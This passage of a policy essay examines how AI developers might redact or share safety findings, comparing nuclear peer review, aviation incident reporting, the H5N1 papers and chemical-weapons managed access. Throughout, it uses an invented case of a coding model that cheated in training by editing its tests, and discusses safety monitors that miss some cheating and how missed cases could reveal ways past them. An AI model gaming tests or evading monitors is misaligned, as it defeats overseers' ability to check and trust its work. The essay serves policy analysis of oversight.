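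The American rules on redaction still leave two large gaps. Both laws mostly require summaries, and a company that omits an awkward detail when it first writes a summary has arguably not redacted anything, so it may not have to explain the omission. The rules also cover only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, so they do not require it to justify what it removes from a report by METR or Apollo.

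Martinez raises the opposite concern, that companies have no right to redact what they send the state in confidence. California and New York both exempt these reports from public records requests and restrict which officials can read them. Trade secrets are somewhat safer in California, because officials there must "strongly consider" the risk to them before passing reports on, while New York officials may consider it but don't have to.

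*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets the state office that runs the scheme consider further publication requirements, including for information about what happened after a critical incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are small sums for companies of this size.

### Eight items from one training run

The companies' case is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Suppose the invented developer must decide what to release about the training run in which its coding model cheated. The ratings in the table are rough, and a company and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about several of them.

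| Item | Commercial value | Danger if published | Value to a safety judgment | What the company could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Medium | Low | Medium | A range, such as 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations |
| Reward design | High | Low | High | The flaw that rewarded cheating and the type of repair, without the full scoring program |
| Environment code | High | Medium | High | A few retired tasks, and the share of all tasks in which the model could edit the tests |
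| Incident transcript | Medium | Low in this case | High | An edited transcript that marks each cut and gives the reason |
| Monitor's detection rate | Low | Medium | High | The rate and its margin of error now; the types of missed cases after the repair |
| Test score | Low after release | Low | Medium | The score, margin of error, pass mark and sample tasks |
| Model weights | Very high | Very high | High, but only to someone who can run the model | A hash of the file; evaluators test the model on the company's computers |
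| Safety staffing | Low | Low | Low to medium | The number of full-time safety staff on the run, without names |

California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so competitors already know that any covered model exceeded that figure. The compute range in the table would give officials and researchers a rough idea of the size of the training run. The top of the range is more than three times the bottom, so a rival could not use it to detect a modest gain in efficiency.

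A company could describe a flaw in its reward design without publishing the code for its training environment, the simulated workspace in which the model practises, including its files, tools and tests. For example, it could write that its scoring program gave credit whenever the tests passed, without checking whether the model had changed them, and that the program now restores the original tests before scoring. Other developers could look for the same mistake without learning how the company weighs speed against accuracy or where it gets its tasks. The public still could not tell whether the fix covers every task, so an evaluator would have to inspect the code and report what she found.

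Editors could remove staff names, licensed code and the names of internal tools from the transcript while keeping the model's reasoning and each step of the cheating. If the transcript contained a working cyberattack or help with a weapon, they would have to cut much more, and the company might only be able to offer a written description.

Suppose a company's engineers test a monitor on 200 transcripts that they know contain cheating, and it flags 170. The company could report a detection rate of 85%, with a plausible range of about 79% to 89%. Readers would learn that the monitor misses a substantial share of cheating, but not how to get past it. They could learn that from the 30 missed transcripts, so the company should fix the monitor before describing them.

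Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold safety staffing, the last item in the table, and it offers little protection to the test score once the model is public. The weights, the full scoring program and most of the environment code are different, because companies have a strong trade-secret reason to keep them private. An evaluator's conclusion can partly replace publication of this material. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the result publicly. For example, an evaluator could confirm that the repair covers every task in which the model could edit the tests, without publishing the tasks.

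### Can confidentiality hide bad results?

A redaction can protect a real secret while hiding a bad result, because the most damaging safety findings are often about how the company trained the model. For example, a developer might remove a paragraph because it "describes proprietary training methods". That may be true, but the paragraph may also contain the finding that the model kept cheating.

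Evaluators can't easily resist excessive redactions, because they may want the company to give them access again. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. METR and Redwood Research stood by the findings in their report on the Hugging Face incident, but acknowledged that worries about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted it.

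The companies reply that they can protect secrets without controlling evaluators' conclusions. OpenAI told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish if it has worked with them before, though it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to it.

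This reply is convincing when an evaluator can state a finding without revealing the secret behind it, as with most of the items in the table. It is less convincing when the reasons for a conclusion are themselves secret, as they partly were in METR's review of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Readers who know that a company made a major redaction still can't tell whether the missing material was reassuring or alarming.

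The American laws offer a partial remedy for the documents they cover. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Both also require companies to keep the unredacted information for five years, so a state investigating a company could compare it with the published version and see whether the company had removed a trade secret or a bad result.

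## Whether confidentiality makes people report more: nuclear power and aviation

The Frontier Model Forum expects AI companies to admit more when the public can't read what they share, but its members have had an agreement to share safety information only since March 2025. American nuclear utilities have reviewed one another in private since the early 1980s and keep their findings from the public. American pilots have sent confidential reports to NASA since 1976, and NASA publishes much of what they report without identifying them.

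### Private reviews between utilities

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough, and recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit they fund and control. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists 12 utility chief executives and two utility presidents on INPO's board.

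INPO has no legal power over a plant. It sends a team, including experienced staff from other utilities, to watch people work, interview them and compare what they do with INPO's written objectives. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, explains that these objectives are broader and more demanding than the NRC's rules. INPO tells a utility what to achieve and lets it decide how. At the time, INPO returned to each plant about every year and a half. It also rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and does not publish the rating.

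The other chief executives do find out. They meet several times a year and have to attend the meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was happening at the company's two nuclear units but less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

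These executives have a financial reason to care about each other's plants. If an accident costs more than a plant's own liability insurance covers, the federal Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of the other reactors help pay. The blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that the utilities realized only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring each other. He also claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. GAO confirms a narrower link. INPO sent its evaluations to a utility-sponsored insurer that covers property damage and the cost of replacement power, but not to the liability insurers. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers still refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. A plant that ignores INPO can therefore lose money even if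 the public never hears about it.

INPO officials told GAO that they opposed wider distribution of the evaluations because it would make utilities and their staff less candid. They also said that a utility that had to defend itself in public might stop aiming for excellence and do only what the law required, and that INPO would become a second regulator. INPO's evaluations list the ways a plant falls short of a very high standard, and a newspaper could easily present such a list as proof that the plant is dangerous. GAO reported the officials' views without testing them.

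### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

*Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees, is the fullest account of INPO's early years and presents the organization as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any one plant would endanger them all.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known example of INPO's influence. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had not fixed the problems. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988 INPO told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate because the fault lay with corporate management, and the chief executive and the president soon left. The NRC could close the plant, but it would have found it much harder to change who ran the company.

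But years of private criticism had not been enough. The company replaced its leaders only after a public order stopped the plant from selling electricity. The Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure can make regulation more effective, but it gives little reason to think such pressure would work without a regulator.

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of an American football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years. INPO had evaluated the plant during that time and NRC inspectors worked there full time, but neither caught it. The NRC had given the plant good marks under its new inspection scheme, which it had tried out in 1999. The owner, FirstEnergy, later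 accepted that prosecutors could prove its staff had misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

INPO responded by issuing *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) across the industry. Confidentiality, which is meant to encourage staff to admit problems, did not help at a plant where staff were misleading the regulator and managers had got used to the leaks. Public inspection did no better. Because INPO keeps its evaluations private, outsiders cannot easily check whether its reviewers had noticed any warning signs.

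Davis-Besse had also had an earlier failure. In the summer of 1984, NRC inspectors examined how the plant was managed. Not long afterwards, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplies water to remove heat from the reactor. NRC staff told GAO that their inspections had concentrated on management and missed the potential for so many failures. The NRC then began examining individual safety systems in depth, from design to testing. An AI evaluator who reviewed a developer's procedures without testing its monitors could make the same mistake.

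### The regulator's public record

INPO has always worked alongside a regulator, the NRC, that can fine a utility or shut down a reactor. The NRC stations resident inspectors at every plant and publishes their findings. Utilities must also report certain events to the NRC, including reactor shutdowns, and the public can read those reports.

Under rules from August 1990, the NRC's resident inspectors had to read every INPO evaluation of their plant, but they could not keep a copy or use the evaluation as grounds for regulatory action. They checked that it was broadly consistent with the NRC's own results and that the utility had reported every significant safety problem to the NRC. The NRC tightened these rules after members of Congress complained that it had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing some of INPO's reports. A similar rule could work for AI. An official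 could read a developer's private review at the company's offices and check that the developer had reported every serious problem to the government.

The NRC normally issues a public notice when it learns of a fault that may affect several plants, and it was issuing about 90 of these a year. GAO found that over two years the NRC decided against a notice in about 12 cases because INPO had already told the industry in private. In February 1990, for instance, NRC staff dropped a draft notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants after INPO sent its members a report on the same fault. As a result, the public did not learn that the NRC thought other plants might be at risk. The loss was limited, because much of the information about each event was already in the utilities' own public reports. GAO still recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had told the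 industry.

Private review can also lead a regulator to inspect less. The NRC did 10 special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to three to six a year because INPO had started doing something similar. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections by 1991. Critics thought the NRC deferred to the industry more generally. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from a group that investigates government misconduct, criticizes the NRC for closing 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any improvements. That figure only suggests deference, since some of the issues may not have needed improvements.

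The NRC is planning to inspect plants less often again. According to Camacho, NRC chair Ho Nieh has justified the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If he is right, the public can't read the most thorough reviews of American reactors, and it will soon have fewer NRC inspection reports to read.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, publishes its reviews of nuclear plants' operating safety by default. Governments invite its teams to carry out the reviews, and the agency releases each report 90 days after delivering it unless the host government asks in writing to keep it restricted. Because governments can withhold reports and choose which plants to submit, the published reports probably give too favourable a picture. Still, governments have hosted more than 200 of these reviews, so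 the prospect of publication doesn't deter all of them.

INPO does contribute to some public documents. It and the NRC jointly prepared *The United States of America Ninth National Report* (2022) for other countries to review under an international treaty on nuclear safety. The report covers the country as a whole and cannot replace an evaluation of a particular plant.

### What the courts assumed about candour

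The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records held by a federal agency, with nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, used the act to ask the NRC for some of INPO's reports on events and faults at plants. INPO's plant evaluations were not at issue. INPO had compiled the reports partly from candid comments by staff and had given them to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent.

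The case took eight years, and much of it turned on whether disclosure would really stop people from reporting:

- In 1987 an appeals court told the NRC to show in detail how releasing the reports would make it harder to get them in future, as the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* describes.
- In 1990 a trial judge ruled for the NRC again, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), on the ground that disclosure would damage the agency's efficiency and effectiveness.
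- In 1991 the appeals court reversed that ruling too, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991).
- In 1992 all the judges of the appeals court reheard the case and sided with the NRC by seven votes to four. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court a year later, wrote the dissent.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the D.C. Circuit changed its test for whether commercial information is confidential. Since 1974 it had treated such information as confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information, or would substantially harm the provider's competitive position. The court kept that test for information companies must hand over, but held that information they give voluntarily is confidential if they would not customarily make it public.

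According to the Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993), the court reasoned that companies would probably stop cooperating if the government released what they had volunteered. Companies that are legally required to report can't stop, so the government's main concern is whether their reports are reliable. Information also counted as voluntary if the agency could have demanded it but had not, so an agency could keep reports from the public by requesting them instead of requiring them.

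In 1987 the court demanded evidence on whether confidentiality produces more candid reports. In 1992 it adopted a rule under which the NRC no longer needed that evidence, so the ruling protected confidentiality without settling the question.

The Supreme Court replaced both tests in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A newspaper had asked for the amount of food stamp benefits that each store had redeemed. As the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains, the court returned to the ordinary meaning of "confidential". Information qualifies if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, though the court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. It no longer matters whether the company volunteered the information or had to provide it.

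Courts have since made agencies show that disclosure would do some harm, because Congress added a general foreseeable-harm requirement to the Freedom of Information Act in 2016. In the Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a journalism professor wanted records from a drug company's application for approval. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* explains that disclosure must harm the company's commercial or financial interests, though the harm need not be substantial. A trial court still considered competitive harm in August 2026, when it let the government withhold parts of documents that came from the meat company Tyson Foods, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026).

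These rulings would probably protect an AI company well if it gave the American government's testing center a private report on a training incident. The center would have the strongest case for withholding details of the training method. It would have a weaker case for withholding a bad test result that revealed nothing about that method, although the company would no doubt argue that publishing the result would drive away customers.

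### The pilots who report to NASA

The aviation system also began with an accident. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The pilots' association AOPA says United had also reported the incident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, which said it hadn't known what to do with the information.

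In May 1975 the FAA set up a reporting programme. Less than a year later it handed the job to NASA, because pilots had an obvious reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes NASA as an "honest broker" with no power to regulate or punish. The system is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA still pays for most of it. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* states that the system's designers wanted the aviation community to trust it.

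A report goes through several steps, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in a flight describes what happened. The top of the form has the person's name and address.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA sends an alert without identifying details to someone who can fix it.
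3. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA returns the top of the form as proof of filing, removes all identifying details and destroys the original report.
5. The reports that analysts select for full study go into a public database.

Reporters also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she broke it inadvertently, sent her report within 10 days and had no other FAA violations in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. The FAA says it is not allowed to ask NASA who was involved, and NASA is not allowed to tell it. NASA says nobody has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality.

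NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports through the system since 1976. It received about 400 a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says the monthly number now generally exceeds 10,000, although it was 8,846 in February 2026.

The promises of confidentiality and limited immunity can't explain all of that growth, because pilots had them from the beginning. Reporting online is much easier than posting a form, and NASA now also receives reports electronically from airlines' own safety programmes. The number of reports also depends on air traffic. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, so a fall in reports doesn't necessarily mean that flying has become safer.

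The reports are also not a representative sample of what goes wrong. Pilots sent 69% of those received in February 2026, while controllers and mechanics each sent about 3%. AOPA says that people sometimes report purely out of concern for safety and sometimes to gain immunity. A pilot who knows that a controller saw her at the wrong altitude has a stronger reason to report than one whose mistake nobody noticed. NASA then selects which reports to put in the public database. Researchers can use the database to find hazards and learn how they arise, but not to work out how common they are.

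Even a small number of useful reports may justify the effort. In February 2026 NASA issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports it received. When pilots complained about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge and move a painted cross. But NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable".

Aviation gives good reason to think that people report more if the recipient can't punish them and won't name them. But that doesn't justify keeping the findings private, since NASA publishes thousands of pilots' mistakes and still receives more reports every month than in its first year. Companies that cite aviation in favour of confidential sharing should therefore be willing to publish the findings with the names removed.

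### What the safety record can show

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output, and by the early 2000s about 90%. Camacho writes that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. He also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

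It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC wrote new rules and put more inspectors in plants, while utilities improved control rooms and trained operators on better simulators. Later, deregulated electricity markets gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their plants running. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Serious accidents are also rare anyway, so their absence doesn't prove much. Carroll and Cebon, writing at MIT, note that supporters treated even the contained effects of Three Mile Island as proof that the system worked, while critics disagreed.

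Isolating the effect of confidentiality is even harder. That would require comparing how many problems plants report to each other in private with how many they would report if they expected the reports to be published. INPO has always promised privacy, so nobody has made that comparison. People can keep reporting without confidentiality when the law requires it, as utilities do in their public reports to the NRC, but Davis-Besse shows that they do not always tell the truth.

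I would give INPO too much credit if I ignored cost, because a review that also saves members money will attract them anyway.

Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, so utilities had a commercial reason to learn from each other with or without a promise of confidentiality.

### Which conditions frontier AI shares

Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry of 1979 in some ways, but it lacks several things that helped INPO and the aviation system work.

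| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Aviation reporting | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms, whose leaders know each other | Yes | No, and anyone involved in a flight can report | Yes |
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Strongly | To some extent | Probably |
| Firms compete for the same customers | Very little when INPO began | Yes, but most reports reveal no trade secrets | Intensely |
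| A regulator can stop operations | Yes | Yes | Only through powers designed for other purposes, in the United States |
| Inspectors are on site by right | Yes | Yes | No; evaluators need an invitation |
| Insurers reward good practice | Yes | Not through this system | No established equivalent |
| Reviewers have agreed standards | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

An incident at one AI company can hurt the others. After the incidents of July 2026, all six companies that signed the White House accord accepted commitments on outside evaluation, although only some had disclosed break-ins. But firms do not automatically act on a shared risk. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, while Oklo, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join within the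 year. A company that has never run a reactor has less to lose from an accident at someone else's, and a new AI developer might be similarly reluctant to join the Frontier Model Forum.

Competition is probably the biggest difference. When utilities founded INPO, most had a local monopoly, so a utility that admitted a problem with its valves did not lose customers to another utility. An AI developer that admits a problem with its training may lose customers to the company it tells. The Forum's members already try to share jailbreaks and monitoring failures privately, and that could still work, but companies are likely to be less open about how they train their models.

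AI companies also have no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors. At Peach Bottom, INPO could push for new leadership while the plant was shut under a public NRC order. If an AI developer ignored its peers, they could complain or stop sharing information with it, but neither they nor its embedded evaluators could force it to stop a training run.

Aviation's protections would need changes too, because removing names protects one pilot among many thousands much better than it would protect an engineer at an AI developer. Suppose the engineer who knew that her colleagues had chosen the quick repair for the coding model could write to a neutral recipient like NASA. If she wrote only that a model had edited its tests, the description might fit several developers, but if she added the date or the size of the training run, her employer could probably tell that the report was about its own project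 and perhaps that she had written it.

An AI researcher would also fear a different punishment from the one a pilot fears. The FAA can promise pilots leniency because it is the agency that fines them and suspends their certificates. The researcher is more worried about her employer, particularly since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. A government agency could not protect her from dismissal by changing its own enforcement policy, so she would need a written promise from the company not to dismiss her for the report, or a law that prohibited it.

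## Whether the sensitive part can be removed: biosecurity and weapons inspection

An engineer's report can identify her even without her name, because the details show which project it came from. Similarly, if a company deletes the dangerous or commercially valuable passages from its safety findings, the rest may still reveal the secret or may be too vague to be useful. Biologists faced this problem in 2011, when a government panel tried to keep dangerous details out of two papers on bird flu. Weapons inspectors usually check a claim on site instead, while the host keeps everything else hidden.

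### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. That year two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

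American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The board had no legal authority to stop publication or demand changes, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It advised the journals to publish the papers without the details that would help someone misuse the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the vote as unanimous. NIH agreed with the advice, and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

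The board wanted to publish the warning that H5N1 might become able to spread between mammals, but not the instructions for making it do so. Governments could prepare for a pandemic with the warning alone. But laboratories that track the virus in birds would also want to know which mutations to look for, and the same list would help someone trying to copy the experiments. Redaction could therefore work only if those laboratories had another way to get the full papers.

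### No channel for qualified readers

*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that the board's chair said the board did not intend to keep the information from people with a legitimate need to know. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the US government developed a mechanism for sharing the redacted details. To run such a mechanism, someone would have had to decide who qualified, check applicants from many countries, send them the details securely and stop them from passing the details on.

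Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Existing law didn't help much either. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* says the federal government bars publication of fundamental research only by classifying it. Classification would have shut out many of the foreign health officials who most needed the details.

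In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva on the two studies. It ended with a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of both papers. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March, questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka, and received a classified security briefing along with unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and evolving.

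This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do serious harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance, and that other countries might resent the United States for withholding the information.

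The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable near-term misuse. They also doubted that its benefits would come soon, since existing surveillance could not detect a newly contagious flu before it spread. Outsiders cannot fully judge who was right, because the board relied partly on information it could not publish.

The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, agreed with the board, according to HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after waiting for the Dutch authorities, who treated sending the paper abroad as an export that needed a licence.

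The board reversed its position after reviewing revised papers with new information, and Berns's account suggests that the lack of a controlled channel for sharing sensitive results also influenced the reversal. The board remained concerned, and said that Fouchier's paper should leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. It also urged the government to build a controlled channel quickly, because it expected more results that only some people should see.

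AI companies could end up in the same position. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a confidential panel to examine hazardous evidence, but it will be too late to choose its members once a company finds that its model gives real help with a biological weapon. A pilot should decide beforehand who may read such a finding, who checks their credentials and whether foreign governments are included.

### American policy since the flu papers

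The day before the board announced its reversal, the US government released a policy that moved the decision earlier, to the funding stage. Funding agencies would review proposals involving any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if the work might have one of seven worrying effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. In 2013 the health department added seven conditions for funding certain work on H5N1, including that researchers expected to share the results widely.

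In effect, the department tried to avoid funding research whose results it might later want to redact. AI companies can only partly copy this approach. Before they run a dangerous test, they can decide who will receive the result, but they often have to run the test to find out whether the model is dangerous.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for research that might make influenza or the MERS and SARS viruses more dangerous. It issued new review rules in 2017 and a broader policy in May 2024. According to Epstein, the 2024 policy covered only government-funded research, so it did not apply to companies that paid for their own work.

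President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was to take effect. It required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen significantly more harmful, until a new policy was in place. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they missed the deadline. The order also called for public reporting on such research, as long as the reports did not compromise national security or an institution's legitimate intellectual property.

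### What biosafety committees publish

American institutions have more experience publishing ordinary safety records than dangerous results. NIH guidelines dating from 1976 require institutions that receive NIH funding for certain genetic research to have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee reviews each project's risks and the precautions researchers will take. It must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution.

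For decades, members of the public could ask for a committee's minutes. NIH now expects institutions to post the minutes of meetings held on or after 1 June 2025 on their websites as soon as the committee approves them. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) lets institutions make "all appropriate and allowable redactions" before posting. NIH also publishes the name and role of every committee member.

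The CITI Program, which trains research staff, takes this to mean redactions for privacy or proprietary reasons, citing a section of the guidelines. Portland State University says it may also remove security-sensitive information. Institutions edit their own records, and the NIH notice does not require them to give a reason for each cut. California's AI law does require developers to justify redactions in the documents they publish under it.

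Most of the evidence about compliance comes from critics. In February 2025, before the posting requirement, the activist Edward Hammond complained to NIH that the University of Southern California was ignoring requests for minutes about planned experiments on H5N1 and other pathogens, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. One complaint is weak evidence of how other institutions behave. Portland State posts minutes, but its page lists a set from July 2026 while also stating that the committee has not met in 2026.

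An earlier case shows why such records can be useful. In 2007 a group that Hammond ran used public records requests to discover that Texas A&M University had not told federal authorities about a laboratory worker's infection with brucella, a bacterium that is a potential bioweapon. The authorities suspended the university's work with the most dangerous pathogens, and it later paid a $1 million settlement. Hammond's group could identify the failure to report without knowing how to grow brucella.

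AI companies could publish similar records, such as minutes of a safety committee's discussion of a training incident, including the decision and who disagreed. If the invented developer's committee approved the repair to its coding model, the minutes could record that the model had edited tests, that two members wanted further checks and that the committee let training resume anyway. Readers would learn about the disagreement without seeing the scoring program, but they would have to trust the company to write honest minutes.

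### How managed access works

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 doesn't rely on the inspected country to edit its own records. Chemical plants and military bases have many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the treaty lets inspectors investigate a suspicion while the host protects the rest. It calls this managed access. The most demanding version applies to a challenge inspection, which one member state can request if it suspects another of breaking the treaty:

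1. The accusing state names the site and describes its suspicion. The treaty organisation's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only by a three-quarters majority.
2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The two sides negotiate the boundary of the inspection area, and the inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site. The host must let them inside the boundary they requested within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
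3. The two sides negotiate how much the inspectors may see at each place inside. The host may take away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether the chemicals listed in the treaty, or their breakdown products, are present.
4. The host may ask for random selection in sensitive areas. It limits how many buildings or rooms the inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which ones.
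5. If the host refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
6. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the two sides agree to extend it. The final report gives the facts the inspectors found and assesses how much access and cooperation they received.

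Random selection is much more likely to catch widespread cheating than a single hidden violation. Suppose a site has 40 similar buildings and the inspectors may enter 10. If one building contains banned weapons, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If four buildings do, they have about a 70% chance of choosing at least one. The host also has to prepare all 40, because it does not know which ones the inspectors will pick.

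The duty to answer a question another way would be especially useful for AI. METR based its spring judgment about monitoring partly on information about model architecture, but Anthropic's later agreement keeps architecture off limits. Under a rule like the treaty's, Anthropic could still protect the architecture but would have to help METR answer the safety question some other way, for example by letting it test how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

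No member state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so most of the evidence that managed access works comes from practice inspections. The organisation has also carried out thousands of routine inspections at chemical plants, where it has to protect commercial secrets. These are useful evidence, but they usually cover plants the host has declared, whereas a challenge inspection starts from an accusation.

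### Trial inspections before the treaty

Governments began national trial inspections in the late 1980s, while they were still negotiating the treaty. They held most of them at their own civilian chemical plants and reported the results to negotiators in Geneva. Inspectors tested procedures for checking records, equipment and chemical samples, and plant managers saw which of their secrets a visitor might learn.

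Britain also held practice challenge inspections at its own military sites. These were harder because inspectors following up a suspicion might need to enter a building full of unrelated defence secrets. British officials concluded that they could admit inspectors even to very sensitive places if they carefully controlled what the inspectors saw. Their experience helped shape the managed access rules.

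Meanwhile, the United States had become more cautious. In 1984 it had proposed that inspectors be able to go almost anywhere at short notice, but by 1991 it was backing a proposal that gave the host more control. The treaty gave inspectors a right to enter the site, but not to see everything in it.

The trials worked as pilots because negotiators could change the rules after seeing what went wrong. But the British teams were inspecting their own country's sites, and nobody was trying to hide a real weapons programme. Trials like these are more useful for learning whether secrets leak than whether inspectors would catch a determined cheat. An AI company could test both by planting a known fault in training records and seeing whether evaluators with limited access find it.

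Managed access did not persuade the United States, which in July 2001 rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention after more than six years of negotiations. It argued that the inspections would not catch violators and would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets. A biological laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and its secrets may be in a strain or a production method. Inspectors can therefore learn a lot about a laboratory and still not know whether it is making weapons.

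AI resembles biology more than chemistry in this respect. The scoring program that would show whether training rewarded cheating may be the company's secret, so covering it would also hide the evidence.

### Information barriers

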